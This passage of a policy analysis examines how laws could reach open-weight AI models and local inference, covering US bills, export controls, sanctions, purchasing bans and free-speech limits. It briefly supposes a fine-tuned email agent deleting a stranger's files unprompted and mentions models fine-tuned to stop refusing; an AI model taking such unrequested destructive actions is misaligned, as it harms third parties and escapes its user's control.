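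A laboratory in Beijing could ignore the tests, but they would still cover American developers such as Nvidia and Thinking Machines Lab. A failed test could also be grounds for ordering American hosts not to carry a foreign model. However, American developers would face a requirement that their Chinese competitors might avoid, and users could easily switch to Chinese models. Those models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face over the past year, according to an August article in Just Security.

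### What the evidence of misuse says about local inference

On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (CyberScoop, November 2026) describes attackers who combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to models.

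This is good evidence that criminals use open models, but weak evidence that they run them locally, because an open model can also run on a rented server or on a commercial service that charges by the token. For a criminal without data-centre hardware, a commercial service is the easiest way to use a large model, and the company that runs it can log requests and close accounts.

Resold access differs from running a downloaded model because it depends on an operator that could have cut the attackers off. A duty on people who run models at home would not have affected those attacks, but better account checks might have prevented some of them.

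The agency also judged that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent versions of known ones, and that good security practice would prevent nearly all of those it had seen. For now, this favours security requirements for the organisations under attack over new rules on models. That would change if a future open model could find kinds of attack that ordinary precautions don't stop.

### Putting duties on the companies in between

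*Responsibility follows control*, an essay on the blog dri.es, proposes that each rule should apply to whoever controls the decision it regulates. For example, the developer decides what to publish, and the maker of a product decides which safeguards it has. The essay supports blocking a release only if product safeguards and rules on use couldn't prevent a serious danger in time, and only with extraordinary evidence. It accepts that the best argument for blocking a release is that publication is effectively irreversible.

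Those two ideas are in tension. If a release can't be undone, waiting for extraordinary evidence is risky, because the clearest evidence of danger may be an attack using the published model. Laboratory tests can provide some evidence earlier, but developers and officials will often disagree about what the results mean, as Anthropic and the government did over Fable 5.

Khawam (2026) takes a similar approach to export law in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. Developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but Khawam argues that export controls can still work at chokepoints, the stages a government can still control. A chokepoint could be the release itself, the hosting site, the cloud company or the chip sale, and each would require different changes to the law.

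BIS can already control private transfers of unpublished weights. It would probably have to change the exemption for published technology before it could stop a developer from posting weights publicly or make a host such as Hugging Face liable for offering them to foreigners.

Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* objects that such controls would end open access while doing little about misuse at home. The first point is persuasive because a public download page is open to foreigners, so the host would have to check everyone's nationality or take the file down. Anthropic couldn't do such checks even for its paying customers. The second point is right about export law, because an American who downloads a file from an American server hasn't exported anything, but a domestic licensing law wouldn't have this limit.

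For models as large as Kimi K3, regulating cloud companies is more promising. In January 2024 BIS proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers and report those who train large models that could help with cyberattacks. A similar rule for inference would be harder to write, because the company knows who the customer is and how many chips they rent but can't tell which model they are running unless it inspects their data. It could ask customers to declare the model. A criminal would lie, but the lie might be an offence and give the company grounds to close the account.

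Restricting chip sales is the least targeted of these options because it affects dangerous and harmless models alike. A seller can refuse a suspicious buyer, but after the sale the owner can run any model on the chip. Small models also run on the chips in ordinary laptops.

### Whom the current proposals would bind

Most recent proposals would bind companies, and would have no effect on a copy that someone has already downloaded.

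| Measure | Whom it binds or would bind | Effect on a copy already on a person's own machine |
|---|---|---|
| The FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI bills | Developers | None |
| Liability for hosting Chinese models | Hosting or cloud companies | None |
| Entity List entry for a Chinese developer | Companies that supply the developer | None |
| Treasury sanctions on a Chinese developer | Americans who deal with the developer | Probably none |
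| US government purchasing bans | Agencies and their contractors | They have to remove it, but private users don't |
| Senator Hawley's 2025 bill on Chinese AI | Importers, probably including people who download | None if the copy arrived before the ban |
| UK offence on generators of child abuse images | Anyone who has one | Keeping it is a crime |

### Three bills in Congress

Members of Congress had proposed three major bills on advanced AI by early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

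Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the proposals and would set no binding federal safety standards. It revises a July bill, H.R. 9925, which Restrepo (2026) thought could become the country's first comprehensive framework for overseeing frontier AI (*The FRONTIER Act Explained*). Independent organisations would do the testing, as they would under the MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff announced on 3 December (Targeted News Service). Schiff's bill goes further by requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

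The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. Its sponsors, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, published an outline on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies deployed them, even internally. Models would have to meet government standards, and the commerce secretary could block a release.

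Hashim and colleagues don't describe special rules for open weights in any of the three bills. All three would bind the developer, and none appears to create a duty for people who download a model. Testing before release would matter more for an open model, because the regulator couldn't correct a mistake afterwards.

The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. It's hard to predict how this would work for open weights. Suppose someone fine-tunes Inkling 2 Mini into an agent that manages their email, and the agent deletes a stranger's files without being told to. Thinking Machines Lab would argue that the fine-tuning caused the accident. If courts held developers responsible for every modified copy, few companies could afford to publish weights. The rule would rarely apply to open models, though, if any change by a user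 were enough to excuse the developer. Deliberate fraud would be a different case, because the user would have intended the harm.

Chinese developers are a problem for all three bills. A Commerce official could refuse approval for the next Kimi model, but Moonshot could publish it anyway. The refusal would have little effect unless it applied to American companies that host the file or run the model for customers.

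Timing is another weakness. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect after 18 months, which means mid-2028 even if Congress passed the bill immediately. That 18-month delay is at least two and a half times as long as AISI's estimate of how far open models lag behind closed ones. Unless the lag grows a great deal, open developers will match the closed models of December 2026 well before the first compulsory test. However, the commerce secretary's emergency power to halt a model would be available almost immediately.

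### Measures against Chinese models

The administration's plans for Chinese open models have more to do with competition than with safety. According to Tech Policy Press, officials accused Chinese laboratories of training on the output of American models without permission and suggested retaliatory restrictions. In July, Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, was certain that some Chinese technology companies would go on the Entity List. Lawfare reports that the options under discussion by September included adding Moonshot to the list, imposing sanctions, and issuing an executive order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models.

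Adding Moonshot to the Entity List would have little direct effect on users, because the list restricts only what people may send to a company. American suppliers would need licences to sell Moonshot chips or software, but an American could still download Kimi K3.

Liability for hosts would have a larger effect, though "hosting" can mean two things. If it means offering the file for download, the order would apply mainly to Hugging Face, and users could turn to foreign sites. If it means running the model for customers, the order would apply to cloud services and cut off the many people who use Chinese models without downloading them. In either case, a firm with its own server and a copy of the model could keep running it, and some customers who lost access to cloud services would probably buy hardware to do the same.

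A president can't create this liability without authority from a statute. One model for such a law is Congress's 2024 act on TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, which set fines of up to $5,000 per user for app stores and hosting companies but no penalty for users. The Supreme Court upheld the act in January 2025, largely because of the data TikTok collected about Americans. That reason is much weaker for weights on a user's own machine, which don't need to send anything to China.

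In a similar case, the Commerce Department banned sales of the Russian company Kaspersky's antivirus software in June 2024 but announced that people who kept using it would face no legal penalties. They would lose their updates, and antivirus software becomes less useful over time without them. A downloaded model doesn't need updates to keep working, so the same approach would put less pressure on its users to stop.

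Sanctions come closer to restricting the download itself. American sanctions often forbid Americans to receive goods or services from a listed company, and downloading a free file from Moonshot's own page might count. The user could argue that the weights are informational materials, which the sanctions law exempts. The user could also cite *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), in which a federal appeals court held that the Treasury couldn't sanction certain cryptocurrency programs because they weren't property, since nobody could own, change or stop them. The developer of published weights likewise can't stop copies from working, but may still own rights in them.

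Remler (2026) argues in *Test, Standardize, Restrict* that neither banning advanced Chinese models nor ignoring their security risks would serve American interests. Government purchasing rules are one way to restrict these models without a general ban.

### Limits on what the government itself may run

Purchasing and device rules already bind some American users. Texas, New York and Virginia barred DeepSeek from government devices in early 2025. The defence authorisation act for 2026 went further, requiring the Defense Department to remove AI developed by DeepSeek, or by the hedge fund behind it, from its systems and restricting contractors' use of such AI in their work for the department. The No Adversarial AI Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in June 2025, would apply a similar ban to federal agencies generally, covering AI from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

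The defence ban regulates local inference by the test in the first section. An analyst at the Pentagon can't load DeepSeek's weights on an official computer, even to summarise a press release. The government can enforce the rule because it is the user's employer or customer and can inspect its own machines.

Its justification is stronger for DeepSeek's app than for the weights. The app sends conversations to servers in China, whereas a copy of the model on a Pentagon server sends nothing unless the surrounding software allows it. The remaining concerns are about the model itself. Webster notes that Chinese models have some political discipline built into their weights, and an agency might worry about hidden flaws in the code a model writes. Testing could find some of these problems, but probably not all of them.

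Hedlin would use purchasing in the opposite direction, by having agencies prefer secure American open models over closed ones where agencies benefit most from customising and hosting a model themselves. This would bind nobody outside the government, but it might give developers a commercial reason to meet safety criteria that no law requires.

### Proposals to penalise downloading or possession

Senator Josh Hawley proposed a much broader restriction in January 2025, days after DeepSeek's R1 model became famous. His Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act would prohibit importing AI technology developed in China. Violators would face the penalties in the export control law, which include up to 20 years in prison for a wilful violation. Downloading weights from a Chinese server would probably count as importing them. It's less clear whether downloading them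 from Hugging Face would, since the file may already be in the United States. Congress hasn't enacted the bill.

Even this bill covers importing the technology, not running it. Anyone who had the weights before the ban took effect could apparently keep using them. Prosecutors would also need to show how and when a particular copy entered the country, which would be difficult if people had passed the file from friend to friend.

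A defendant might rely on *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people send in a card before the post office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The Court found that the law interfered with their right to receive it. The precedent would help only if a court treated model weights as speech.

The British government has gone further, but for a much narrower group of models. Its Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, would make it an offence to possess a program or file made or adapted to generate child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. The offence would apply to a model on someone's own computer even if they had never run it.

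Legislators could justify that offence because the file has no legitimate purpose. The same approach would be hard to defend for Kimi K3, which people mostly use for ordinary work. It might be easier to defend for a copy that someone had deliberately fine-tuned to design biological weapons, but a court would need a way to distinguish that copy from one merely altered to stop refusing requests.

### Whether a licence to publish weights would be constitutional

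In the United States, a law requiring permission to publish weights would face a First Amendment challenge, and legal writers disagree about whether weights are speech. Rozenshtein (2024) argues in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that weights mainly work as instructions for a machine. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) similarly concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights.

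An article in Lawfare takes the opposite view, arguing that language models have a clear claim to count as "pure speech" because developers make them from human expression and the models imitate it. The government would then have to satisfy strict scrutiny, the most demanding test courts apply to restrictions on speech. The article accepts that lawmakers can still regulate AI systems if they are careful about exactly what they regulate.

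It is unclear whether model weights are speech, so *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends that any licensing regime include First Amendment protections from the start. A court that later decided weights were speech would then have less reason to strike the regime down.

The Supreme Court described such protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship. The Court required the censor to decide within a short, fixed period. To forbid a film, the censor had to go to court itself and prove its case, and the court had to rule quickly. Under the same rules for weights, a developer would submit a model and could publish it when the deadline passed, unless the agency had persuaded a judge to intervene.

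Export licensing doesn't work like this. The appeals court panel in Daniel Bernstein's encryption case objected that the export rules set no firm deadline for decisions and provided no meaningful judicial review. Congress has since exempted most export control decisions from the law that ordinarily governs judicial review of agency decisions. A new statute along the lines of the MONITOR Act could include both protections, so it would probably have a better chance in court than an amendment to the EAR.

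The protections have drawbacks. A month may be too short to find every dangerous ability, and a judge might have to assess secret tests of hacking or weapons knowledge. If the agency lost in court or ran out of time, the weights would become public permanently.

A licence to publish would bind the developer, and hosts too if it covered redistribution, but not the user. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* suggests borrowing from the certification of aircraft designs, the staged approval of drugs and the rules for preventing nuclear accidents. These fields also regulate users. American law requires pilots to have licences, patients to have prescriptions for many drugs, and companies to get permission before possessing certain radioactive materials. A legislator who copied these fields in full would also regulate people who run models.

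### What a ban would mean for other countries

In *Where the Weight Lies*, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) ask what a ban on open-weight models would look like, whether anyone could implement it, and how it would affect digital sovereignty, which is a country's control over the technology it depends on.

A ban on publication by American companies would be the easiest version to carry out, because the companies are few and known. Removing models that are already public would be far harder. Developers have made more than 200,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models, according to Just Security. A host ordered to remove Qwen would have to decide which of these still counted as Qwen, and anyone could upload a renamed copy.

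*A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, from the think tank CNAS, also connects open weights with sovereignty. A country without its own leading AI company can rent access to a closed model or run an open one on its own machines. The June order gave foreign governments a reason to prefer the open model. An American ban on publishing open weights would leave such a country with Chinese open models and the few from other countries.

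This is also Hedlin's main reason for opposing a ban. If American developers withdrew, the rest of the world would rely on Chinese models, and the United States would have less influence over their safety. Hedlin adds that the two governments would find it easier to agree on safety standards if both countries had advanced open models, because each would be giving up something comparable. The argument depends on American developers making their open models safer than the Chinese ones. That would require research that hasn't yet succeeded, since no safeguard is known to withstand determined fine-tuning.

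### Whether China may restrict its own releases

Uren reported in July 2026 that the Chinese government was apparently considering export restrictions on AI technology, including open-weight models. Chinese companies publish most of the capable open models, so such restrictions could affect local inference more than any of the American bills.

China has the means to restrict the release of model weights. It keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies need permission to export, and in 2020 it added the kind of recommendation technology that TikTok uses, which gave the government a say in any sale of the app. Webster thinks Beijing could certainly stop companies from releasing weights, whether by law or in other ways, and infers that officials didn't consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk.

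These releases have benefited China by putting its technology into products around the world, and they may bring customers to Chinese cloud companies. They also suit laboratories that lack the chips to serve every user themselves. In a speech that July, President Xi Jinping called for openness in AI but also for security and "controllability". Webster reads the speech as a sign that the government hasn't decided how to balance these goals.

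Webster doubts that dissidents' use of open models would lead to a crackdown, as some observers expect, because the Chinese government already checks identities and monitors the platforms through which anyone could reach a large audience. Webster thinks a more likely reason for a crackdown would be a model that could help people attack Chinese computer networks, and a future open model might well have that ability.

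Chinese restrictions would bind the publishers, but people abroad could keep running the versions they already had. By Raschka's figures, the best American open model is about three months further behind closed models than the best Chinese one. If Chinese companies stopped publishing, open models could therefore fall about three months further behind at first. The gap might widen more later, because American developers also learn from what Chinese laboratories publish.
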